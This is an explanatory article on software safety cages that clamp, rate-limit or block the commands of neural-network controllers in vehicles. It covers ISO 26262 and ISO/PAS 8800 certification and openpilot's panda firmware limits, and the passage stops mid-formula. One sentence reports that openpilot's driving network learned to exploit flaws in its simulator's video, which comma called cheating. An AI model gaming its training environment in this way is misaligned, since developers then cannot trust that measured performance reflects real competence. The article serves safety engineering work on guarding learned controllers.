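# Software safety cages: fixed and context-dependent limits on neural network outputs

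## What a safety cage is and how it limits a network's output

A software safety cage is a small program that sits between a controller and the machine it drives. It compares each command with a set of limits and changes or blocks any command outside them. Engineers have used cages in robots, aircraft and cars, usually where they could not check the controller itself thoroughly enough. *Safe automotive software* (Heckemann, Gesell and colleagues, 2011) proposed automotive cages that adapt to the situation. Safety filters, shields and run-time assurance are closely related.

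A neural network is a function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a training procedure has tuned on examples or by trial and error. A network whose output commands a machine, for example through its pedals, steering or control surfaces, is a learned controller. Nobody wrote its rules down, so engineers can't read them to find out what it will do in conditions absent from its training.

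### The control loop

In a machine under computer control, sensors such as cameras, radar and speedometers measure the machine and its surroundings. The network turns those measurements into a command, usually one number or a few. Without a cage, the command goes straight to an actuator, the part that physically carries it out, such as a throttle, brake or steering motor. A cage checks the command first and sends the actuator either the same command or a different one. The machine moves, the sensors measure the result, and the cycle repeats many times a second.

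Many cages take as input both the command and the system's current state, such as its speed, altitude or distance to the next vehicle. A run-time monitor, software that observes the system while it operates, supplies the state. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) defines such a cage as a function that takes the state and the controller's desired command and returns the actual command. The function must first keep the machine within its safety constraints, and should otherwise keep the actual command as close as possible to the desired one. The definition does not refer to the controller's internal workings, so the controller could be a network or a human pilot.

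### Why engineers guard a network they cannot verify

Verifying a network means proving that its output has a stated property for every input in a given range. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call this an open problem. One of the competition's test networks is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, so size alone is not the obstacle, but the question for that network is only whether altering some pixels of a particular picture can change its label. The test set also includes vision transformers, which have a more complicated design, and their proposers cut them down to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. The problems closest to machine control, which concern the stability of a controlled system or a certificate for its behaviour, use networks of 275 parameters in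 one case and 1,000 to 4,000 in another.

Proofs are harder for control tasks because they have to cover the machine as well as the network. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that scaling gets worse when the network controls a system with strongly nonlinear dynamics, and that even specifying what the network should do can be hard. Developers also retrain networks often, and each new version would need a new proof.

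A cage lets engineers verify a simpler component instead of the network itself. Sha calls this principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and illustrates it with sorting in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose a programmer has a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify and a slow one that has been proved correct. The fast program runs first, through an interface that lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. A short check then confirms that the list is in order. If the check fails or a timer runs out, the slow program sorts the items instead. The result is therefore always correct, whatever is wrong with the fast program.

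Sha notes that the analogy between sorting and driving is imperfect. A program can check whether a finished list is sorted, but it often cannot determine whether a steering command is the right one. It can sometimes determine whether the machine could still recover after the command, and that weaker test is enough for safety.

Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, manufacturers analyse hazards, set safety goals and give each goal an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). The level, from A to D, sets how rigorously they must develop and check the function, with D the strictest. Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues argue in *Safe Deep Neural Network-driven Autonomous Vehicles Using Software Safety Cages* that if engineers can validate the cage to a high standard, they can relax the requirements on the network.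 Aviation already has a comparable arrangement. In Sha's example, a flight guidance system certified only to Level C of the aviation software standard issues commands to an autopilot certified to Level A, the highest.

That relief applies only to the hazards the limits cover. A cage on the pedals, for example, does not prevent steering errors. Hobbs and colleagues also warn against using the safety layer as a substitute for some prior confidence in the controller behind it.

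### Static limits, rate limits and dynamic bounds

The simplest cage consists of one line of arithmetic, the clamping rule:

u = min(max(u_net, lower), upper)

Here u_net is the network's command, lower and upper are the limits, and u is the command that reaches the actuator. The inner step raises any command below the lower limit to that limit, and the outer step reduces any command above the upper limit to that limit. Commands between the limits pass unchanged. In a car, for example, a single number might represent both pedals, from −1 for full braking to 1 for full throttle. With limits of −0.5 and 0.3, a command of 0.8 becomes 0.3, a command of −0.9 becomes −0.5, and a command of 0.1 stays the same.

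Static limits are constants that the designer chooses in advance. A cage that uses them needs no sensors or memory, so a tester can cover it with a handful of cases, and a broken radar cannot affect it. Its weakness is that the same two limits apply in every situation. A car needs hard braking in an emergency and strong acceleration to join a motorway, and static limits wide enough for both will also allow either one at the wrong moment.

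A rate limit restricts how far the command may move in one time step. If r is the largest permitted change and u_prev is the command the cage sent in the previous step, the clamping rule applies with

lower = u_prev − r and upper = u_prev + r.

Rate limits fall between constant limits and limits that depend on the surroundings, because they change over time but can be computed from the previous command alone, without information about the road. Suppose r, the largest change allowed per step, is 0.05 and the loop runs twenty times a second. If the network's output jumps from zero to full throttle, the pedal takes one second to reach full throttle, and a glitch lasting one step moves the pedal by only a twentieth of its range. The same limit also slows correct responses in an emergency, so a change from full throttle to full braking would take two seconds.

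The last layer of many networks already clamps their output, but this does not make the output safe. The network that Kuutti and colleagues trained to follow another car ends in the function tanh, which squeezes any number into the interval from −1 to 1. Hobbs and colleagues class tanh as "smooth clamping", next to the hard version max(−1, min(1, u)). A static cage with limits of −1 and 1 would never change this network's output. That interval describes only what the pedals can do, and the same pedal command can be safe in one situation and unsafe in another. An output of 1 means full throttle, which is harmless on an empty road but dangerous ten metres behind a lorry.

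Telling the two cases apart takes a dynamic bound, a limit that the cage recomputes during operation from the observed state x:

u = min(max(u_net, lower(x)), upper(x))

Two measures of x are common for following another vehicle. Time headway is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by one's own speed, and time to collision is the same distance divided by the closing speed. A car travelling at 25 metres per second, ten metres behind a lorry, has a headway of 0.4 seconds. If the lorry is travelling at 20 metres per second, the time to collision is two seconds. If the lorry is also travelling at 25 metres per second, the gap is not closing and time to collision gives no warning, although the car would have almost no time to react if the lorry braked. Headway requires no assumption about what the lorry will do next and is still 0.4 seconds, so Kuutti and colleagues base their minimum-braking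 rule on both measures.

A dynamic bound has to act while a permitted command can still prevent the dangerous event. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not yet broken the rule against hitting walls, but no use of the pedals can prevent a crash. If a car can brake at a constant rate a and has distance d left, the highest speed from which it can stop in time is √(2ad), and the limit has to keep the car below that speed.

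*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) turns this relation into an upper limit on the pedal command. For a red light, the limit is (√(2ad) − v)/k, clamped between −1 and 1, where √(2ad) is the stopping speed, v is the car's current speed and k is a scaling constant. The guard softens this limit when the system is unsure of the light. If the braking rate is 5 metres per second squared, the stop line is 40 metres away and k is 5 metres per second, the stopping speed is 20 metres per second. At 18 metres per second, the upper limit is 0.4, so the car may still accelerate moderately. At 22, the limit is −0.4, so the car brakes at least that hard whatever the network's output. The guard has a separate limit for steering. Because each rule restricts only one of the two commands, picking the nearest permitted pair amounts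 to clamping each command on its own.

The extra freedom makes the cage depend on accurate sensor readings. If the radar reports sixty metres when the actual distance is ten, the limit rises and full throttle passes as though there were no cage. Rules can also conflict. For example, a rule meant to keep clear of a vehicle behind could push the lower limit above the upper limit that a red light imposes. The clamping formula then always returns the upper limit, without an error message. That may well be the right result, but designers should know that it follows from the order of min and max in the formula.

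### What happens when a command breaks a limit

Clamping leaves the network's command in place and removes only the part that exceeds the limit. This works well when the command is in the right direction but too large. It helps much less when the direction is wrong. If the network steers left where the road bends right, a clamp on the steering only makes the left turn gentler.

Blocking discards the command, but a moving machine still needs one, so the designer has to specify a replacement, such as the last accepted value or a fixed braking action. If the controller can try again after a rejection, a dangerous command may also eventually be accepted. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider a statistical check that wrongly accepts a dangerous proposal 5% of the time. If every proposal is dangerous and the checks err independently,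 the chance that at least one gets through is 40% after ten attempts and 92% after fifty. They propose computing the complete set of permitted commands from the observed state, before any proposal arrives, and controlling the probability that this set contains anything dangerous. Limits computed from the state alone already define such a set, so repeated attempts can't get a dangerous command through, provided that every command between the limits is safe.

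Disengagement takes control away from the network and gives it to a person or a simpler controller. The Simplex architecture is the classic automatic version. It pairs a high-performance controller that hasn't been fully verified with a simple, verified one. A decision module switches to the simple controller before the machine leaves the region from which that controller can still recover. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a second controller, based on the older control laws of the 747, can handle. The backup has to keep the aircraft safe, but it need not fly as well as the normal controller. According to Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, the main drawback is that when engineers estimate the recoverable region too cautiously,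 the module switches too early and loses the better controller's performance unnecessarily.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists rules for returning control to the network among the requirements of safe switching, along with enough lead time for sensor and switching delays. If the network regains control as soon as the machine is back inside the boundary, the machine may cross it again at once. This can cause chatter, a rapid alternation that wears out actuators and unsettles passengers. Hobbs and colleagues associate chatter with hard switching and present a solution using filters that adjust the command gradually. Jäger and colleagues describe chatter in those filters too, when small fluctuations near the boundary turn a constraint on and off. Keeping the backup in control until a separate release condition is met avoids the problem, but the network spends less time in control.

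### Missed dangers and unnecessary interventions

An intervention is any time step in which the cage changes or blocks the network's command. A cage can err by letting a harmful command pass or by intervening unnecessarily, when the network's command would have been safe. For a cage with the same information, tighter limits lead to fewer errors of the first kind and more of the second.

The right balance between unnecessary and missed interventions depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues compare lift doors with the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, which pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit terrain. A lift door that reopens for no reason is a small annoyance compared with one that closes on a person. In the F-16, unnecessary interventions are a safety problem. One pilot said a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, and they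 would then lose its protection entirely. The system's designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions.

Some unnecessary interventions happen even when every sensor reading is correct. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) attributes them to a common design that tests whether the backup manoeuvre would be safe if it began almost immediately, rather than whether the network's own course is safe. For example, a car may be halfway across a junction when its backup manoeuvre is to stop. Stopping there would be dangerous, so the test fails and the filter intervenes, even though the car would have cleared the junction by driving on for two more seconds.

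Bensalem and colleagues describe the extreme case of a monitor that raises a warning on every input. The network behind it is safe but useless. At the opposite extreme, a cage with limits of −1 and 1 behind a tanh layer adds no protection because the layer's outputs always lie within those limits, so the cage never intervenes.

Between these extremes, the quality of the observations limits how low the combined error can go. Wan and colleagues prove that when two situations call for different safe decisions, α + β + δ ≥ 1, where α is the risk of permitting something dangerous, β is the shortfall from full usefulness, and δ measures how well the available readings separate the two situations, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Suppose fog makes an empty road and a road with a stopped lorry look almost the same to the sensors, so that δ is 0.1. A cage that holds α to 0.01 then has a β of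 at least 0.89, so its usefulness on the empty road is at most 11%. Changing the cage's limits only moves error between α and β, and lowering both requires readings that separate the two roads better.

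## The automotive proposal for cages that adapt to traffic

The automotive proposal was a response to a certification problem and came before neural networks were common in cars. In 2011 ISO was about to publish ISO 26262, and manufacturers had to work out how driver assistance systems that brake or steer on their own could comply with it. Many such systems depend more on complex algorithms than on hardware. Heckemann and colleagues warned that certifying them could be very complex or even impossible, and proposed adaptive software safety cages to avoid this problem.

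### Why complex driving software struggles with ISO 26262

Engineers who apply ISO 26262 rate each hazard on three scales: how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard can arise, and how hard it would be for the driver to prevent the harm. A hazard at the top of all three scales gets ASIL D. Each step down any scale lowers the level by one. Hazards below ASIL A are labeled QM (quality management) and require only the manufacturer's normal quality process.

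*Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) reports two trends that concerned Heckemann's group. Future cars would manoeuvre without the human driver on whom existing safety concepts relied, and vehicle software was becoming so complex that engineers could hardly show it was free of faults. Removing the driver raises the required Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). A frequent and potentially fatal hazard is rated ASIL B if nearly every driver could avert it, but ASIL D if there is no driver.

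Neural networks later made the problem worse. ISO 26262 prescribes code reviews and coverage tests, which confirm that the test cases have run every part of a program. A typical network performs the same multiplications and additions for every picture, so testers can run all the code with one picture and still not know how the network will handle the next.

### The 2011 architecture

Heckemann's group presented a reference architecture, a template that manufacturers could adapt to particular vehicles. Borg and colleagues describe its cage as an independent mechanism that continuously monitors sensor input. The cage distinguishes a valid area of operation, which engineers consider safe, from an invalid area that can lead to hazards. When the control function is about to enter the invalid area, the cage triggers a safe action, such as an emergency stop or a switch to reduced functions.

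Heckemann and colleagues argue that this separation makes verification by formal proof practical. They cite research on model checking, which searches every reachable state of a model for a violation, and on hybrid automata, which combine discrete modes such as "following" and "emergency stop" with continuous quantities such as speed. Both methods become unmanageable as the model grows, but they may work for a cage with three modes and a few variables even when a complete driving function is too large.

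### How a cage could lower the network's ASIL

The authors also claimed that their architecture would reduce the safety requirements on the control function. For a network that controls the pedals, the argument has five steps:

1. The hazard analysis assigns ASIL D to accelerating into the vehicle ahead.
2. For the network to cause this accident, it must command the acceleration and the cage must let the command through.
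3. If the cage blocks every such command, the car is safe from this hazard whatever the network's output.
4. ISO 26262 lets engineers divide a safety requirement between redundant, sufficiently independent elements, a step called ASIL decomposition. They can divide ASIL D into D and QM, C and A, or B and B.
5. The engineers give D to the cage and QM to the network.

The last step makes the scheme attractive for neural networks, because QM doesn't require the code reviews and coverage tests that work poorly on them. The step is valid only if the cage is independent of the network, covers the hazard and itself meets ASIL D.

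A cage protects much better if it fails independently of the network. Suppose the network issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, and the cage misses one such command in 10,000. If the two fail independently, a dangerous command reaches the pedals once in 10 million hours. Now suppose that one in 100 of the network's dangerous commands comes from a radar fault that also disables the cage. The rate rises to about once in 100,000 hours, a hundred times as often. Improving the cage's own code would barely lower it.

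Engineers can't settle the matter with such numbers alone, however. Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems* that ISO 26262 sets no target failure rates for software and instead prescribes development and verification methods. Engineers therefore have to use the design to show that the cage is independent of the network. For example, a crash of the network's program must not stop the cage, and the network must have no route to the actuators that bypasses the cage.

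Coverage is harder to establish, because a network can cause more than one kind of accident. An upper limit on acceleration does not prevent unwarranted braking, which can cause a rear-end collision. A static limit on braking would reduce that hazard but also weaken emergency stops. A cage that permits hard braking only when there is something to brake for has to detect obstacles, which is a large part of what made the original function complex. Until some limit covers unwarranted braking, the network keeps the full ASIL for that hazard.

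Because the cage itself must meet the high level, there is also a limit to how much development effort the arrangement can save. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a recent version of the argument, in which a complex AI component in an ASIL D function works alongside a simpler monitor, built for example to ASIL B, and a verified mechanism that brings the car to a safe state. This is hard to reconcile with the decomposition rule. Two elements at ASIL B can share an ASIL D requirement, but then the AI component has to reach ASIL B as well. If it stays at QM, the safety mechanism has to meet ASIL D on its own.

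The network's quality still matters when the decomposition is valid. In the numerical example, a network that errs ten times as often causes ten times as many accidents, because the cage still misses one dangerous command in 10,000. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) criticises the common practice of leaving QM-rated AI components out of rigorous safety evaluation. Slightly inaccurate predictions or biased training data can still lead to hazards, particularly in perception. The criticism matters most when the cage uses such a component's output to set its limits.

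### What a dynamic bound adds to the safety-critical core

A static limit on acceleration needs only a stored number, a comparison and a connection to the actuator, all of which must meet the high ASIL. A limit based on the distance to the vehicle ahead also needs a sensor to measure that distance, software to decide which detected objects are in the car's lane, and a calculation that converts distance and speed into a limit. An error in any of these additional parts can raise the limit when it should fall, so they are all part of the safety-critical core. Engineers must develop each one to the cage's ASIL or justify a further decomposition.

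Heckemann and colleagues relied on multi-sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors into one estimate, to support their cage. Fusion can make the estimate more precise. If a radar and a camera each measure distance with a standard deviation of 2 metres, and their errors are independent, the average of the two readings has a standard deviation of 2/√2, or about 1.4 metres. To allow for error, a cage might subtract three standard deviations from the measured distance before computing its limit. This margin is 6 metres with one sensor and about 4.2 metres with both, so fusion would let the car drive about 1.8 metres closer to the vehicle ahead.

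Fusion can also expose a broken sensor. The 2011 paper cites work that detects faults using the innovation, the difference between a sensor's reading and the value a model predicted. If a lorry was 30 metres away a tenth of a second ago and the radar now reports 60, the reading is physically implausible and the cage can discard it. Errors common to both sensors are more dangerous because the two readings still agree. If a workshop calibrated the radar and camera against the same faulty reference, both will be wrong by a similar amount, and so will their average.

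Fusion software is the kind of complex algorithm that Heckemann's group considered hard to certify. An adaptive cage therefore moves part of the certification problem from the control function to the sensing, which helps manufacturers only if the sensing is easier to certify. That is plausible for a cage that uses radar to measure the distance to one vehicle, but much less plausible for one that has to recognise pedestrians, junctions and traffic lights.

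Designers can contain some of the damage from a sensor fault by placing a static limit U above the dynamic one:

upper = min(U, upper(x))

A faulty reading can then raise the effective limit to U but no further. The cage also needs a rule for missing data, such as a fallback to a second, stricter static limit when the radar stops reporting. Both additions need no new sensors and almost no new code. However, U restricts the network even on an empty road, and the fallback slows the car down whenever the radar fails.

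### Limits for particular dangerous situations

Adler, Feth and Schneider (2016), in *Safety Engineering for Autonomous Vehicles*, proposed a similar mechanism called a "safety supervisor". As Borg and colleagues describe it, the four-step method identifies the most critical combinations of behaviour and situation. Engineers then build a supervisor tailored to the malfunctions behind those combinations, rather than trying to draw one boundary around all safe driving. The result is five constraints, each tied to an ASIL, including one that forbids the car from accelerating when it is close behind a slower vehicle.

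An ASIL applies to the combination of an action and a situation, because the danger of an action such as acceleration depends on the situation. Accelerating close behind a slower vehicle can cause a serious collision, and cars are in that position every day. If no driver is there to brake, the hazard rates near the top of all three scales. The constraint that prevents it gets the same ASIL, as do the sensors that establish that the other vehicle is close and slower. A constraint against a milder hazard needs less rigorous development.

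Under the clamping rule, the ban on acceleration is about the simplest dynamic bound possible. The upper limit on the pedal command is 0 when the distance is below a threshold and the car is closing in, and 1 otherwise. This needs far less sensor accuracy than a limit that varies continuously with distance, because a measurement error matters only if it moves the reading across the threshold.

The constraint is simple, but it usually can't prevent a collision when a car is two seconds from hitting a lorry, because it only releases the accelerator. It stops the network from making the situation worse, but something else has to apply the brakes. Kuutti and colleagues later used a simulator to test cages that impose a minimum amount of braking instead.

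It is also unclear how many tailored constraints a car needs. Borg and colleagues conclude from the work of Adler's group that different systems may require different cages. For instance, a ban on accelerating towards slower vehicles does not help when a car turns across a cyclist's path.

### What practitioners thought

By 2017, when Borg and colleagues gathered their evidence, the complex function was usually a deep neural network, one with many layers. Their project brought together Swedish research institutes and companies including Volvo Cars and the truck maker AB Volvo. They held six workshops with industry experts. At the same time, they reviewed the literature, following references from 14 initial papers until they had 64. They then surveyed 49 practitioners, 20 of whom worked mainly in the car industry and 14 in aerospace.

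The literature peaked twice. Most of the work from 2002 to 2007 concerned neural networks in adaptive flight controllers, and from 2013 onwards most concerned cars. The review recommended that carmakers learn from the earlier aerospace work. In the survey, 29 of the 49 respondents said their organisations found it particularly difficult to verify and validate features based on machine learning. Only ten thought their organisations were well prepared.

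Borg and colleagues chose safety cages as the next step for their project and gave three reasons. The workshop participants had strongly encouraged it. The industry already used the concept in physical vehicles, so it seemed feasible to build a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. The team also considered neural networks ready for novelty detection, which means recognising inputs unlike the training data.

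The proposed cage depends on novelty detection because it monitors the network's input rather than its commands. When an input looks too unfamiliar, the cage hands control to a "safe track", a conventional program without machine learning. This can catch problems before the network produces a command. But the monitor can miss mistakes the network makes on ordinary images, and it can reject strange images the network would have handled correctly. A cage on the output avoids both errors because it checks the command against the situation, but it needs a reliable measurement of that situation.

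The evidence for the recommendation is fairly thin. Survey respondents rated five groups of solutions, none of which was a safety cage, and preferred simulated test cases. Support for cages came mainly from the workshops, where the project's own industrial partners were well represented. One automotive architect in the survey did write, unprompted, that any autonomous driving would have to stay within "guard rails". The study did not build or test a cage.

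The participants' doubts were mostly about certification. They did not know whether ISO 26262 should treat a network as a software unit or a component, or what complete test coverage would mean for one. They asked whether engineers could count a misclassification as a hardware failure and apply the standard's numerical targets for hardware. They also worried about both missed and false detections. In their running example, a camera system that detects animals on the road, a missed animal could lead to a collision and a false detection to needless emergency braking. The authors doubted that incremental updates to ISO 26262 would be enough and called for new standards.

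### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires

ISO has since published one such document, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800. It extends ISO 26262 to AI components in production vehicles. It also extends ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a sensor performs poorly in fog. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) calls ISO/PAS 8800 the most comprehensive guidance on machine learning risks among the standards it compares, but concludes that even together these standards do not fully cover the limitations of deep networks. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026.

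ISO/PAS 8800 does not prescribe a cage. According to its introduction, AI applications vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptable risk. Manufacturers must instead construct a safety argument for each project. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, lists what that argument must include. Developers must define sufficient measures, in the architecture, the development process or both, to make the AI components meet their safety requirements and to reduce the risk from remaining errors. They must then argue that the combination of measures is effective. If the AI system meets its requirements for only some possible inputs, they must report this to the team responsible for the surrounding system, which can add a safeguard there.

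A cage is one way to meet these requirements. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026) go further in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, arguing that learned controllers in open environments need a run-time mechanism with provable guarantees. Hawkins describes a more modest measure for a network that recognises traffic signs. A conventional program first checks each camera image and rejects those that are too dark, too noisy or damaged by dead pixels. A rejection can put the vehicle into a safe state.

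The same example requires the network to detect a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames and to place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. A cage that relies on the sign detector would have to allow for both missed signs and position errors. The position error has little effect, because for a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared, placing a sign at 41.2 metres instead of 40 raises the calculated maximum speed for stopping at the sign only from 20 to 20.3 metres per second. But if the network misses the sign in every frame, the cage sets no speed limit for it.

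ISO/PAS 8800 also has a chapter on measures during operation, which covers technical safety measures in the vehicle, data collection in the field, and periodic re-evaluation of the safety argument. A log of the cage's interventions could provide some of the field data. For example, a sudden increase in interventions after a software update would suggest that the new network behaves differently or that the sensors used to set the limits have a problem.

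Which safety standards apply to the cage depends on its inputs. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that conventional components remain under ISO 26262 even when they are part of an AI system. A cage with static limits therefore falls under ISO 26262, while the network it constrains falls under ISO/PAS 8800. If the limits depend on distance, ISO 21448 also applies, because a radar that is working correctly can still miss a stationary lorry. If the cage relies on a neural network to identify the lorry, ISO/PAS 8800 applies to the cage too.

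## openpilot: mostly fixed limits, with the driver as backup

Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from comma.ai (comma for short), is already in use on public roads with a safety cage made almost entirely of static limits. Owners add a device to their car, and openpilot then handles lane centring and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed or a distance to the car ahead. By March 2025 it supported more than 300 car models. It is a Level 2 system, so it steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road at all times and be ready to take over.

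The safety code checks only the commands, so the same limits can apply whichever neural network chooses the car's path. Comma has replaced that network many times. In 2021 the company began shipping networks that did not rely on lane lines or other hand-coded features. *openpilot 0.11* describes the first version trained entirely in a learned simulation, in which a second network with 2 billion parameters generates the driving video. That version shipped on 17 March 2026, according to *comma.ai openpilot* (2026). In the older, hand-coded simulators, the driving network had learned to exploit flaws in the simulated video, which comma calls cheating.

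### How the safety code filters commands

openpilot divides the work between two processors. The main one runs the network and the ordinary control software, which turns the network's plan into commands for the accelerator, brakes and steering. The other, the panda, is a microcontroller (a small computer on a single chip) between the main processor and the car. According to *Welcome to panda*, the introduction to its source code, the panda's safety firmware comes from opendbc, comma's software library for communicating with cars.

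A car's computers exchange messages over shared wiring called the CAN bus. The panda reads those messages and can add new ones, such as a request to steer left with a certain force. According to the library's guide, *opendbc*, the panda starts in a silent mode and sends nothing. The main processor must then select a safety mode, which depends on the make of car because different makes use different messages.

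From then on, the panda forwards control commands only if they comply with the limits and a variable called "controls_allowed" is true. Turning on cruise control sets the variable to true. Cancelling cruise control or pressing the brake sets it to false, and the panda then blocks every command to steer, accelerate or brake.

The panda blocks an excessive command instead of clamping it. The control software on the main processor has already clamped commands to the same limits or tighter ones. In 2024, for example, the control software for Toyotas limited acceleration to 1.5 m/s², although the safety limit was 2 m/s². The panda should therefore have little to block in normal driving, and a blocked command suggests a fault on the main processor.

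After the driver brakes, the commands stay off until the driver engages the system again, even if the driver releases the pedal. This rule prevents control from switching rapidly back and forth between the driver and the system. The conditions for disengagement have changed. In 2018, openpilot gave up control when the driver pressed the accelerator or brake, opened the driver's door or unlatched the seat belt. In August 2026, comma's documentation page *Safety* listed only the brake pedal and the cancel button as ways for the driver to retake control immediately.

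*Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, which comma wrote when its device was the earlier EON, claims that because of this separation "none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network". In it, comma invites users to experiment with the models, tuning and sensors as long as they don't change the panda code or the driver monitoring. In 2018 comma classed everything on the main processor as QM, the ISO 26262 label below ASIL A.

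This only partly resembles the division of an ASIL D requirement between a cage at D and a network at QM. In that scheme the cage blocks every command that could cause the accident, whereas the panda lets many such commands through and the driver has to prevent the accident. When the EON was current, comma also acknowledged that the panda was not an ASIL D microcontroller, although a car's electric power steering has to meet that level. For this reason openpilot steers only through messages that the manufacturer designed for driver assistance, and the steering unit's internal limits still apply in addition to the panda's.

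### The limits and what they depend on

The figures below come from different years, and comma adjusts them for each make of car.

| Limit | Value | Year of figure | Information it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration and braking | +2 to −3.5 m/s² | 2018 | None |
| Steering torque, General Motors | 3 newton metres (Nm) | 2024 | None |
| Rise in steering torque, Toyota | Zero to maximum in 1.0 or 1.5 seconds, depending on the model | 2024 | Previous command |
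| Sideways movement | At least 0.9 seconds of full actuation per metre | 2026 | None; the steering limits have to achieve it |
| Steering torque against the driver, General Motors | Falls once the driver resists with more than 0.65 Nm | 2024 | Driver's torque on the wheel |
| Steering-angle rate, Toyota | 15 degrees per second at 5 m/s, 7.5 at 25 m/s | 2024 | Speed |

The acceleration limits are strictly static. In 2018 comma described them as more conservative than the recommendations of ISO 22179, a standard for cruise control that works down to a standstill. Its Toyota code still used the same two numbers in 2024. *Safety* now cites ISO 15622, the standard for adaptive cruise control, as the basis for the speed control limits.

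Even so, a car's motion can vary under a constant limit on commands. General Motors cars of that period took separate commands for the accelerator and brakes, and the same brake command slows a car less on a downhill road. The 2024 code for these cars therefore allowed commands equivalent to −4 m/s², while another part of the software was supposed to keep the average over two seconds above −3.5 m/s². A strict command limit of −3.5 m/s² would have been simpler, but it would have left the car with too little braking downhill.

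Steering torque is how hard the system tries to turn the wheel. In the 2024 Toyota code the maximum was 1,500 internal units, and each command could exceed the last by at most 15. At 100 commands a second, reaching full torque took one second. On other Toyotas the step was 10, so it took 1.5 seconds. Torque could fall by 25 units per command, which allowed it to go from full to zero in 0.6 seconds. The faster decrease makes sense because the system's safe state is to stop steering. The code also kept the command within 350 units of the torque the steering motor was actually producing, which prevents the command from rising far above the actual torque when the motor isn't responding.

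Rate limits restrict good commands as well as bad ones. In 2026 comma introduced a road test in which openpilot makes the car weave gently at 30 mph, so that its sideways acceleration swings from 1 m/s² left to 1 m/s² right and back every two seconds. Following this pattern exactly requires changing the acceleration by up to 3.1 m/s² per second. A Tesla Model Y followed it closely, but a Kia EV6 fell behind because of a limit on its steering rate.

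The requirement on sideways movement comes from ISO 11270, the standard for lane-keeping assistance. *Safety* translates its limits into 0.9 seconds of maximum actuation to move the car one metre sideways. If the sideways acceleration were constant, the distance moved would be

distance = ½ × acceleration × time²

and one metre in 0.9 seconds would correspond to about 2.5 m/s². A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a lane 3.6 metres wide has 0.9 metres on each side, so the worst permitted steering command would carry it over the line in slightly less than 0.9 seconds.

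### Steering limits that use a little context

A steering motor can produce more torque than a person can resist, so the static maximum alone might not keep the driver in control. In 2018 comma required that a driver be able to correct openpilot's steering with less than 3 Nm of extra torque. On a steering wheel with a 19-centimetre radius, 3 Nm is about 16 newtons at the rim, roughly the weight of 1.6 kilograms.

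One way to meet the requirement is to lower the limit when the driver resists. With the 2024 settings for General Motors cars, the largest permitted steering torque in newton metres is

upper = 3 − 4 × (T − 0.65)

clamped between 0 and 3, where T is the driver's torque in the opposite direction. A driver who rests a hand on the wheel and resists with 0.5 Nm doesn't change the limit. At 1 Nm the limit falls to 1.6, and at 1.4 Nm it reaches zero. The driver thus wins the contest with less than half of the 3 Nm allowed in 2018, without having to disengage the system first.

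This dynamic bound needs one additional measurement, from a torque sensor that power steering requires anyway. The measurement is also good evidence of whether the command is wanted. The cage can work without identifying why the driver is resisting, because an attentive driver has seen the road, which the code does not observe. If nobody is holding the wheel, however, T is zero and the full 3 Nm remain available.

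Some cars take a steering angle instead of a torque. The steering unit then applies whatever torque it needs to reach the requested angle, so the cage has to limit how quickly the angle changes. The safe rate falls as speed rises, because a small turn of the wheel that barely matters in a car park can move the car into the next lane on a motorway.

The 2024 Toyota code for the 2023 and 2024 RAV4 handled this with a short table. The steering angle could increase by at most 0.3 degrees per command at speeds up to 5 m/s (18 km/h), and by at most 0.15 degrees at 25 m/s (90 km/h) or more. At 50 commands a second, those limits were 15 and 7.5 degrees per second. Between the two speeds the limit fell linearly, so at 15 m/s it was 11.25 degrees per second. The limits for turning the wheel back toward the centre were 18 and 13 degrees per second. *openpilot docs*, an index of the code from April 2024,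 includes a test of the panda's own angle limits for Toyotas, with speed thresholds, so the panda also enforced a speed-dependent limit.

A rough calculation shows how much sideways motion this table allowed. Passengers and drivers notice jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. If the tyres don't slip,

sideways jerk = speed² × steering rate / (steering ratio × wheelbase)

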